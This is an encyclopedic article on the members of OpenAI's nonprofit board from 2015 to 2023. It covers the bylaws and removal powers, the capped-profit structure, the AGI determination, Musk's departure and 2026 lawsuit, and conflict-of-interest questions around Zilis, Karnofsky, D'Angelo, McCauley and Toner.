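# Members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2015 to 2023

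## The nonprofit board and its legal powers

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as OpenAI Inc., a charity incorporated as a nonprofit in Delaware. Thirteen people sat on its board before the leadership crisis of November 2023: the co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the operations chief Chris Clark, and Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Yoon, Tasha McCauley, Shivon Zilis, Will Hurd and Helen Toner. From 2019 the board also controlled a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested billions of dollars. By November 2023 the business was reportedly valued at $80 billion and the board had six members, unusually few for a company that size, as the BBC noted in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*.

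Most of the outside directors were unpaid. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a compilation of the charity's tax returns, shows no pay in any year up to 2023 for Hoffman, Karnofsky, D'Angelo, Yoon, McCauley or Toner. Zilis received $200,000 in 2020, $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022, and Hurd received $67,433 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. The charity was small, and its directors mattered because of the company they controlled. In 2022 the charity took in $44,485 and held assets of just under $19 million.

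### What the directors owed, and to whom

A charity has no shareholders to elect its directors or vote them out, as an ordinary company does. OpenAI's founding papers are public because the charity had to register in California, and its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes the certificate of incorporation and the bylaws. Under the certificate, dated 8 December 2015, the corporation has no stock, and its property is permanently dedicated to its charitable purposes. No director, officer or other private person may profit from its income or assets. If the corporation closes, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to another charity or to a government.

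Ebrahim (2026), a Tufts University scholar, explains that a nonprofit's board makes the key decisions and is accountable for the mission. Board members may not take a share of the nonprofit's earnings. If a nonprofit owns a business, outside investors can share in the business's profits, but they typically cannot sit on the nonprofit's board or vote on who does, because that would create a conflict of interest.

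A Delaware court described the duty of charity directors in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), holding that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The ruling is quoted here from Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring of OpenAI. Not for Private Gain also points out that the duty could be enforced by the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, and of California, where it kept its assets.

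In 2015, the nonprofit's purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to open-source the results "when applicable". An amended certificate of April 2020 replaced this with the aim of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI, OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This broad wording left much to the directors' judgment. They could turn down profitable business for the sake of the mission, and outsiders had few criteria for judging their decisions.

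### The bylaws

The bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016, and OpenAI filed them with California in August 2017. They set out who could remove whom.

Many nonprofits have members who elect the board. At OpenAI the directors were the only members, and they automatically gained and lost membership when they joined and left the board. Acting as members, they alone could elect and remove directors, set the number of seats and amend the bylaws. They also voted on any proposal to dissolve the corporation, sell substantially all its assets or change its certificate. The bylaws called for annual elections, but directors stayed in office until they were replaced.

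Members could remove a director at any time, "with or without cause". They could do so without a meeting if a majority of all members signed and dated a written consent. They did not have to notify the other members or the director being removed beforehand. When OpenAI registered in 2017, it named three directors, so any two of them could have removed the third this way.

The same people faced stricter rules when they acted as a board. Under the bylaws, the president or any two directors could call a special meeting, but each director had to get 48 hours' notice in person, by telephone or electronically, or four days' notice by post. The notice had to give the date, place and time, but not the purpose. A director who attended waived any objection to short notice, unless he or she came only to object. A majority of the directors in office made a quorum, and decisions needed a majority of those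 present. The board could act without meeting only if every director signed.

The table below applies these rules to OpenAI's nine-member board at the start of 2023 and its six-member board that November.

| Procedure | Notice | Nine directors | Six directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members sign a written consent | None | 5 signatures | 4 signatures |
| Members or directors vote at a meeting | 48 hours, or four days by post | 5 present, at least 3 in favour | 4 present, at least 3 in favour |
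| Directors sign a written consent as a board | None | All 9 signatures | All 6 signatures |

The board elected the president, who under the bylaws was also the chief executive, and it could remove that person with or without cause, subject to any rights in an employment contract. A chief executive who also sat on the board, as Altman did, could block a written consent of the board by not signing it.

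His colleagues had two ways around that. They could call a meeting on 48 hours' notice and outvote him, or a majority of the members could sign a consent removing from the board anyone likely to object. The signers would then be the whole board, and they could dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent. On a board of six, four people (the number who removed Altman in November 2023) could complete both steps in an afternoon without telling the other two.

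Press accounts tend to confuse the rules for the board with those for the nonprofit's legal members, who were the same people. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week after Altman's removal, credits the board with the right to add or remove directors by majority vote. The bylaws reserve that right to the members, who could use it without notice, whereas a majority of the board could not dismiss an officer without notice.

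OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation says that the corporation "shall not have any members", but its bylaws make every director a member. Delaware law does not allow bylaws to contradict a certificate, so the members' powers were legally uncertain in 2016. OpenAI nonetheless acted as if it had members. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit told the tax authorities that its directors were its members, and that the members elected the directors and approved changes to the governing documents. The amended certificate of 2020 may have removed the contradiction.

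The bylaws set a maximum of seven directors, but OpenAI (2019) publicly named eight in March 2019, and its tax return for 2022 lists nine. The members had the power to raise the limit, but it is unclear whether they did, because no amended bylaws from before November 2023 have come to light. On its 2023 return, OpenAI answered "No" when asked about significant changes to its governing documents since the previous return. The 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed later bylaws, from October 2025, under which dismissing the chief executive takes two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

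The bylaws had fairly loose rules on conflicts of interest. OpenAI could sign a contract with one of its directors, or with a firm in which a director had a financial interest or held a board seat. The contract was valid if the board knew the material facts and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if its terms were fair to OpenAI. The interested director could attend the meeting and count towards the quorum. These rules predated the subsidiary, and OpenAI added stricter ones after investors arrived.

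### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and did not believe donations would cover it. On 11 March that year, it announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, and limited partners put in money but do not manage it. OpenAI Inc. was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

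OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" company because it limited what investors could earn. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI agreed on the cap with each partner in advance and expected lower caps in later rounds.

A cap that high takes effect only if a company succeeds on an enormous scale. Until then, the nonprofit's financial share was slight. Not for Private Gain, which later compared the old and new structures, put the share at about 2 percent, based on reporting from 2023, plus the right to all profits above the caps. On its tax return for that year, the nonprofit described its interest as small and reported no income from it. Its control came from its position as manager and had little to do with how much of the business it owned.

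By 2023 a chain of companies had replaced the partnership. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit businesses below it, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025). These businesses included OpenAI Global LLC, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. Keeping control also protected the charity's tax exemption. OpenAI said in its tax returns that it had no written policy on joint ventures, but that it kept control of the subsidiaries so that they would serve its charitable purposes.

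Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, includes a promise to stop competing with another safety-minded project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first. The same warning appears on the front page of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of the companies in the group. The page states that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try.

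The 2019 announcement also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including every decision on payouts.

Fortune (2023) reported a stricter rule, under which no director could hold any financial interest in OpenAI. That does not fit OpenAI's own account, and it seems inconsistent with the tax return for 2023, in which OpenAI reported that three of the thirteen directors and officers listed held profit-sharing interests in a related company. OpenAI did not name the three, but eleven of the thirteen had been directors that year, so at least one of the three had sat on the board.

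The number of independent directors depended on the definition. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate hearing that the board "remains majority independent" and that its independent directors held no equity. The 2019 announcement had divided the board only by employment, into three employees and five outsiders. On its tax return for 2020, when the same eight people were serving, OpenAI counted only four as independent. Under tax rules, independence also depends on money a director receives, and the $200,000 Zilis received that year probably explains the difference.

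None of the investors, not even Microsoft, had a formal say in the board's decisions, and the board could overrule them on any question. But they did have leverage. According to another Fortune (2023) article, they could withhold future funding, and Microsoft could also withhold the computing power that OpenAI's technology ran on.

### Deciding when AGI has arrived

Unlike ordinary company boards, OpenAI's board also had the power to decide when the company had attained AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the 2023 wording of a page on OpenAI's website about the company's structure: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." OpenAI has since rewritten that page, and *Our structure* now describes the arrangements of October 2025.

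A great deal of money depended on the board's power to declare that a system was AGI. Any such system would fall outside Microsoft's licence and its other commercial terms with OpenAI. Documents leaked in July 2025 indicated that the contract gave OpenAI's board sole authority to make this declaration, and that Microsoft could have lost access to future models as a result, according to Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation*.

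Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, told Fanatical Futurist (2023) that leaving such a decision to a board would be "unusual" in many circumstances. But she said OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission and regarded humanity as their beneficiary, whereas a for-profit board serves its investors. On that reasoning, the directors were the right people to decide, since most of them were not supposed to gain or lose from the decision.

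The definition of AGI gave the board little help. "Most economically valuable work" has no test or threshold, so people who agree on what a system can do may still disagree about whether it qualifies. A majority of the small board could have decided the question by vote, with Microsoft's access to the technology at stake. The board did not declare AGI before November 2023. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any such declaration, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

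## Elon Musk, his co-founders and Shivon Zilis

### The first directors

On 20 November 2015, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk a plan for the new charity's board. He proposed himself, Musk and Sutskever as directors, who would elect two outsiders by majority vote. He also wanted the bylaws to require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published these emails while Musk was suing it.

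OpenAI started with a smaller board than Altman had planned. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed from tax returns and archived web pages, reports that Altman and Musk became co-chairs on 11 December 2015 and that Altman told Vanity Fair they were the only directors.

Chris Clark, OpenAI's first chief operating officer, had joined the board by the end of 2016. OpenAI's tax return for that year, as compiled by the charity-data site Siviq, lists him as a part-time director and chief operating officer, paid $40,942. It lists Brockman and Sutskever only as employees. When OpenAI (2017) registered in California, it listed Clark as president and director, so on paper he ran the charity. Jonathan Levy, the secretary and treasurer, sometimes appears in lists of early directors, but the registration does not list him as one.

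Brockman and Sutskever first appear as directors in the return for 2017, alongside Musk, Altman, Clark and Holden Karnofsky. The month the two joined is unclear. The California registration, which OpenAI filed that August, lists neither of them, but it may have been out of date, since it also omits Karnofsky, who according to Loeber had joined in March.

Clark's departure is also undated, but the tax returns narrow it down. A charity's annual Form 990 lists everyone who was a director at any time in the year. The 2018 return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, still lists Musk, who left that February, but describes Clark only as chief operating officer and secretary. Clark signed the return himself, so a mistake about his position is unlikely. He probably left the board in 2017. He remained an officer, and ProPublica lists him as secretary and treasurer in 2022.

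By March 2019 the three employees on the board were all founders. Brockman was chairman of the board and chief technology officer, Sutskever was chief scientist and Altman was chief executive. All three kept their seats until the crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever and three other directors removed Altman.

### Four seats out of twelve

In the summer of 2017 the founders came to think that a charity could not pay for the computers they wanted. Sutskever told Musk and Brockman on 12 July that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI's income that year was about $33 million. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, an adviser and go-between, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been the right structure at first but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him. On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the world's best players at a one-on-one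 version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for "the next step".

About six weeks of negotiation followed, much of it about control. On 4 September Zilis wrote to Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50 and 60 percent of the new company.

The founders considered a plan that would have given Musk a majority stake and almost complete control of operations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Musk would have filled four of the company's twelve board seats, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have had one each.

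Musk would have filled four of the twelve seats, one more than his three co-founders combined. His appointees would have needed three more votes to carry a decision on a full board, and the other five directors could have voted against him. But a majority shareholder can usually replace a company's directors, unless the owners have agreed otherwise, so Musk would have had more power than four seats suggest. On the charity's board he had one vote, like every other director, and the charity had no shares.

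Musk told the jury in 2026 that his majority stake was meant to shrink quickly as new investors came in. If it had shrunk, his control of the company would have depended more and more on the four seats.

The founders disagree about why the plan failed. OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms in September 2017 because they would have given him "unilateral control" of the organisation and its technology, contrary to the mission. Altman testified that the co-founders felt no single person should control AGI, and that Musk was a poor fit for the company, as reported in Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*. Musk testified that the others "had gone back on what they had agreed". He had come to believe they wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves.

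Zilis's testimony gives Musk's version only limited support. She described weeks of talks about many ideas and said the four founders never all agreed on any of them. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, paraphrased her as calling some of the ideas "crazy". Musk had also wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to staying for two years and to not recruiting OpenAI's employees if they left, but they never accepted.

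On 15 September 2017, Musk created Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. That makes it hard to argue that he opposed a for-profit arm as such. It does not contradict his argument at trial that he had no objection to for-profit AI companies, only to turning a charity into one. According to Zilis, the founders never discussed replacing the nonprofit with a for-profit corporation.

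### Why Musk left

According to OpenAI, Musk said in January 2018 that the organization would certainly fail unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. The merger did not happen, and he left the board the following month.

OpenAI gave a different reason at the time. Its announcement said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that Musk's departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". It also said that he would continue to donate and advise. The press initially repeated this explanation. *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group* (Huddleston, 2018) did so on 21 February. The tax return dates his resignation to that day, while Loeber dates his departure to 20 February. Loeber also says that Musk "is removed", but the return lists him as "Resigned", and there is no sign that the other directors used their power to vote him out.

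Musk's co-founders now say he left after failing to gain control of OpenAI. The company wrote in 2024 that it had refused him a majority stake and complete control, and that he "told us we would fail". Altman testified that Musk's departure improved morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach.

Musk testified that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017. He called the co-founders' reversal on his stake and board seats the "final straw". He and OpenAI place the break at the same point in the negotiations, but each blames the other for it.

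Musk's official reason for leaving was a "potential future" conflict with Tesla, but the conflict already existed. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pointed out at trial that Musk had helped recruit the OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy to Tesla. Savitt also showed the jury an email in which Musk told an executive at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that he had "no problem" with approaches to OpenAI's staff. Musk answered that people should be free to work where they want. But a director who helps other companies hire the charity's researchers has divided loyalties. The conflict was a fair reason to leave, but the official explanation left out the quarrel over control, which both sides later described under oath.

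Musk stopped funding OpenAI soon after he left, despite the promise of further donations. He had given $38 million in all. At the launch in 2015, OpenAI had said he was committed to eventually giving as much as $1 billion.

### The 2026 verdict

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. He wanted both men removed from their posts, the for-profit business dismantled, and up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit.

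On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury deliberated for less than two hours. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted it and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

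Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit for suing was three years, so the verdict implies that Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. The jurors answered only questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

They did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk, or whether his donations had created a trust that he could enforce, and they did not have to choose between the two accounts of 2017. The account of the twelve-member board still rests on testimony from witnesses with a stake in the case, though emails from the time support parts of it.

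Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge had already suggested that an appeal would be difficult. No ruling on an appeal is known.

### How Zilis came to the board

Zilis was working in AI investment when Brockman offered her the job of chief operating officer in OpenAI's early days. She declined because she thought a laboratory with no products did not need a chief operating officer, and offered instead to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, dates her advisory role from 2016. She met Musk through that role and later worked for him, including at Tesla and Neuralink.

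Zilis's two roles overlapped during the 2017 talks. She discussed funding options with OpenAI's leaders and often reported their conversations to Musk and his employee Sam Teller. The founders knew this and used her to communicate with Musk. She testified that "candidly they were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes."

After Musk left the board in 2018, Zilis asked him by text whether she should "stay close and friendly with OpenAI to keep info flowing" or start to distance herself. She also asked for guidance on "how to do right by you". Gold reports in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness* that Musk told her to stay close, and that he planned to try to recruit several OpenAI employees to Tesla.

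Altman later invited her to become a director. She testified that she accepted because few people were interested in pursuing AGI for the benefit of humanity. Altman knew that she worked for Musk, but the trial coverage does not suggest that he knew about the text.

The sources disagree about when she joined. In the post announcing the capped-profit company, dated 11 March 2019, OpenAI lists her among the directors and leaves out Sue Yoon, an outside director. Most other records point to 2020:

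| Record | Zilis | Yoon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post of 11 March 2019, in its current form | Listed | Not listed |
| OpenAI's new homepage of 11 March 2019, according to Loeber | Not listed | Listed |
| OpenAI's website in November 2019, according to Loeber | Not listed | Listed |
| Tax return for 2019 | Not listed | Listed |
| Tax return for 2020 | Listed | Not listed |

Reports of the trial also say Zilis served from 2020 to 2023. OpenAI's tax return for 2019 does not list her, as it should have if she had served for any part of that year. The omission is not conclusive, because OpenAI's returns have gaps. The 2018 return omits Reid Hoffman, although Loeber reports that Hoffman's LinkedIn profile dates his arrival to March of that year. But if Zilis had served in 2019, OpenAI would have had to leave her off both its homepage and its tax return, and keep listing Yoon on both.

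So 2020 is the better date. OpenAI may have updated the names in the 2019 post after Zilis replaced Yoon. The post now has a footnote saying that the list shows the board as of 11 March 2019, but there is no known copy from that week to confirm it.

### Zilis as a director

In 2021 Zilis had twins with Musk through IVF. She had signed a confidentiality agreement and did not tell the board. When a news outlet told her in July 2022 that it was about to publish the story, she informed Altman and Brockman.

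The directors considered whether Zilis should stay on the board and decided that she could. Brockman testified that she had called her relationship with Musk "platonic", and that this was why the board kept her. He said that he learned of their personal relationship only later. Zilis told the court that she and Musk had been romantically involved years earlier.

The board's decision was defensible on competition grounds in 2022, because Musk had not yet started his rival company, xAI. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's 2018 announcement, which treated Tesla's work on AI as reason enough for Musk himself to leave. The directors also relied heavily on what Zilis told them. OpenAI had a conflict-of-interest policy, but according to its 2018 tax return, the chief operating officer enforced it by giving a yearly reminder and answering any questions.

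Zilis's most important recorded vote as a director was in favor of the 2023 agreement in which Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk later argued that this was the deal by which his co-founders "stole the charity". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy raised the vote in cross-examination. She also got Zilis to concede that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or not to create a for-profit subsidiary.

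Zilis said she later changed her mind, citing Musk's criticism of the investment and the role of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in Altman's return in November 2023. She testified that the protections the founders had built into the nonprofit seemed to have been "ripped out or lost its teeth". She was a co-plaintiff in Musk's lawsuit but withdrew before the trial. Her vote is better evidence of what she thought of the deal as a director than her later testimony is.

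She had more doubts about a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. Helion had not shown that it could do so at scale, and both Altman and Brockman had invested in it. They disclosed their interests and did not vote, in keeping with the bylaws. Zilis still found the proposal "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". She counted it among several incidents that made her worry about Altman's candour, although she considered him a friend.

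Zilis resigned on 23 March 2023, according to Loeber, who could find no stated reason when he compiled his timeline that November. In messages to a friend, which became evidence at the trial, she wrote that she had to leave because Musk's "effort has become well known". She wrote that there was "nothing to be done" when the father of her children was starting a competitor that would recruit from OpenAI, and that she was "bummed" to go.

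### What Zilis told Musk

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Zilis had kept Musk informed about the company's decisions while she was a director. They also said she knew before the public did that he was planning a competitor. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she was on the board. When asked whether her loyalties were divided, she said she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity".

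Gold concluded from the evidence that Zilis "effectively served as a conduit" between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own company in 2023. Her own messages leave little doubt about this for the years before she joined the board. Her 2018 text shows that she was willing to pass on information and looked to Musk for direction, but she sent it about two years before she became a director and took on a director's duties to the charity.

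The evidence that Zilis acted for Musk is weaker for her time on the board. The messages Gold quotes come from 2018 and from the weeks around her resignation, and none shows her relaying board business to him. Her vote for the Microsoft agreement also fits poorly with the idea that she was there to act for him.

The claim that Zilis knew of Musk's plans early is more plausible. She wrote that his project had become "well known", which suggests she had already heard of it, though it doesn't show for how long. If she had known for some time, she should have told the other directors, since the project would compete with OpenAI for staff.

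Both sides had reasons to press their version. OpenAI wanted to show that Musk had known about its plans for years, which would mean he had sued too late, and Zilis was his partner and the mother of four of his children. The jury did not need to settle the matter, because other documents showed that Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary when OpenAI created it and had considered investing. He declined, but said he was "supportive in spirit".

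## Directors recruited from outside: Karnofsky, D'Angelo, Yoon, McCauley and Toner

### The Open Philanthropy grant

Holden Karnofsky joined the board in March 2017, while Musk was still a director. He was the first member who had neither founded OpenAI nor worked there. He ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he had started with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Moskovitz's wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

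Karnofsky's seat came with a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, spread equally over three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) thought that general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Karnofsky would become a director and oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other board member, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with the broader proposal.

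Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build AI capable of transforming society and had the researchers to do it. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only studied the risks. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in this field, so it preferred to be in a position to respond to whatever happened.

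OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had not always agreed. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce or increase the risks from AI. It might increase them, for instance, if laboratories needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, but it expected new ones.

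Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems act as their designers intend) where promising work existed, intensive study of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with outside groups concerned about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

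Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which had relied largely on its technical advisers when it ranked OpenAI among the two best candidates. Karnofsky would also be overseeing the safety work of an organisation that employed his housemates.

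### Criticism of the grant

Some observers thought $30 million was a low price for a seat on the board of a charity whose backers had pledged $1 billion, but the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (not the OpenAI director Reid Hoffman) thought it was expensive. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if OpenAI did not need the money, it must have been getting something else, which he took to be Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He worried that donors would later see the grant and assume that people who cared about AI safety approved of OpenAI.

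Several readers objected in the comments. One asked what OpenAI had to gain from an endorsement, since it already had famous founders and could hire anyone it wanted. Another pointed out that the $1 billion had only been pledged, so $30 million might matter a good deal. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because Open Philanthropy would be helping to expand an organisation that he believed was increasing the danger from AI.

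The reader who doubted the pledges was right, since even Musk gave only slightly more than Open Philanthropy did. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, leaving the charity with "an extremely short runway of cash". According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Altman also said that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million. He named Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, as one of the major donors. The grant was therefore important to OpenAI, which weakens Hoffman's claim that it was a token payment but strengthens his fallback argument.

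People connected with Open Philanthropy have disputed that the grant sped OpenAI up. They say OpenAI would certainly have got started without it, and would probably have raised money from investors earlier and so created its for-profit company sooner. On that view, the grant may even have slowed OpenAI down. Critics reply that OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from those investors or raise less money. Altman's figures show how short of money OpenAI was, but not what investors would have offered it in 2017.

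It is also hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved as a director. His defenders say he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. According to one secondhand account, an Open Philanthropy employee credited the seat with positive changes but could not describe them because of a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders cannot check the claim. OpenAI adopted its main safeguards against investor control in 2019, when Karnofsky was one of eight directors, but there is no public evidence of who argued for them.

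### Karnofsky and Anthropic

Karnofsky left in the autumn of 2021. By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, with her brother Dario. According to Loeber, Karnofsky cited the potential conflict of interest. Loeber found no announcement from the time and could not establish the exact date he left, but OpenAI removed his name from its website between October and November.

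The conflict had arisen some time before he left. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic had gone to the board with other researchers "to try to push Mr. Altman out". They left OpenAI after the attempt failed. The newspaper dated these events to 2021 and attributed the account to three people familiar with them. The quoted passage does not name the scientist, but the description fits Dario Amodei.

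If the report is accurate, Karnofsky was on a board that had to consider a complaint from his brother-in-law. It is unclear whether he took part in the discussion or how he responded. Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley were also directors at the time, so they had probably heard serious complaints about Altman, and left him in place, at least two years before they voted to remove him in November 2023.

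Karnofsky later went to work for Anthropic himself. Fortune (2025) reported on his hiring in February 2025.

### The recruits of 2018

When Musk left in February 2018, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Karnofsky remained on the board. OpenAI said it planned to add another director, and by the end of the year it had added four, including Reid Hoffman. Outsiders then held five of the eight seats.

Adam D'Angelo joined on 24 April. He was the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website, and had been Facebook's chief technology officer. Sue Yoon followed in September, according to her LinkedIn profile, and left in November 2019. She had been an entrepreneur in residence at First Round, a venture capital firm, and later led robotics projects at Google. Little else about her time as a director is public, and Loeber found no official announcement of her appointment.

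Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and AI educator, joined in November 2018, according to her testimony at the 2026 trial as reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), which calls her Natasha. The best earlier evidence, OpenAI's 2018 tax return, lists her but doesn't say when she joined. She testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI. She thought it was "oriented around its mission" and that its structure would help it resist pressure from investors.

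It is unclear who proposed D'Angelo, Yoon or McCauley. Their backgrounds suggest that OpenAI wanted people with experience of technology companies, which could have helped a board of three founders and a grantmaker, but no known statement from the time gives that as the reason for choosing them.

Quora, which D'Angelo ran, later developed Poe, a platform for AI chatbots that relied partly on OpenAI's technology and partly competed with it. Loeber considered this "too close" and thought D'Angelo should have resigned from the board when he began working on Poe. Reid Hoffman had stepped down in early 2023 over possible conflicts with his investments, and D'Angelo's conflict was more direct because he was running the business himself.

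The objection has some force. The bylaws had a procedure for contracts with a director's firm, so OpenAI could properly have sold its technology to Quora. Competition is harder to deal with through a single vote, because a director who runs a chatbot business can benefit from knowing what OpenAI plans to release and when, even if he never votes on a contract. But Loeber did not accuse D'Angelo of misusing his position, and there is no public evidence that he did. It is unclear whether D'Angelo or OpenAI ever answered the criticism.

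### Toner's appointment

OpenAI announced Helen Toner's appointment on 8 September 2021, when she was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She oversaw CSET's data-driven research on AI policy and had studied AI in China. In the announcement, OpenAI (2021) also mentioned her earlier job at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI strategy.

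OpenAI presented Toner as an expert on safety. Altman praised her "emphasis on safety, which is critical for our efforts and mission", and Brockman said he valued her thinking about long-term risks. The announcement also highlighted a paper she co-wrote for CSET, which called for new ways of testing AI models and for sharing information about accidents. OpenAI did not say who had proposed her.

Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner as his successor because she had worked for his organisation, she arrived as he was leaving, and his seat "appeared to be permanent". The first two points make it plausible that Karnofsky suggested her, but they are not direct evidence. The board could have found someone with her experience in AI policy in other ways, and she could have joined before Karnofsky left. OpenAI's tax return for 2021 lists both of them, as it would whether or not their terms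 overlapped.

Loeber went further in a footnote and described Toner's seat as "bought-and-paid-for". A reader objected that the deal with Open Philanthropy had run for only three years, and wrote that Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but could not have forced her onto the board.

Open Philanthropy's three-year funding commitment to OpenAI ran until about March 2020, roughly 18 months before Toner's appointment. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy said that Karnofsky would join the board, but it did not claim a right to choose his successor. It also planned a thorough review before deciding whether to renew its funding.

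Open Philanthropy had no right to fill Karnofsky's seat when he left, unless OpenAI had signed a separate agreement that has never become public. Under the bylaws, every director stayed in office until replaced, and only the sitting directors could elect a successor. If Karnofsky had not yet left in early September 2021, he was one of nine directors and had one vote. He had stayed on after the three years, which may be why the seat looked permanent.

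Loeber was also concerned about Toner's and McCauley's independence because both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. A third member of that board worked for Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought two directors with such close ties to one "ideological" organisation would vote alike, and that McCauley should have given up her seat at OpenAI.

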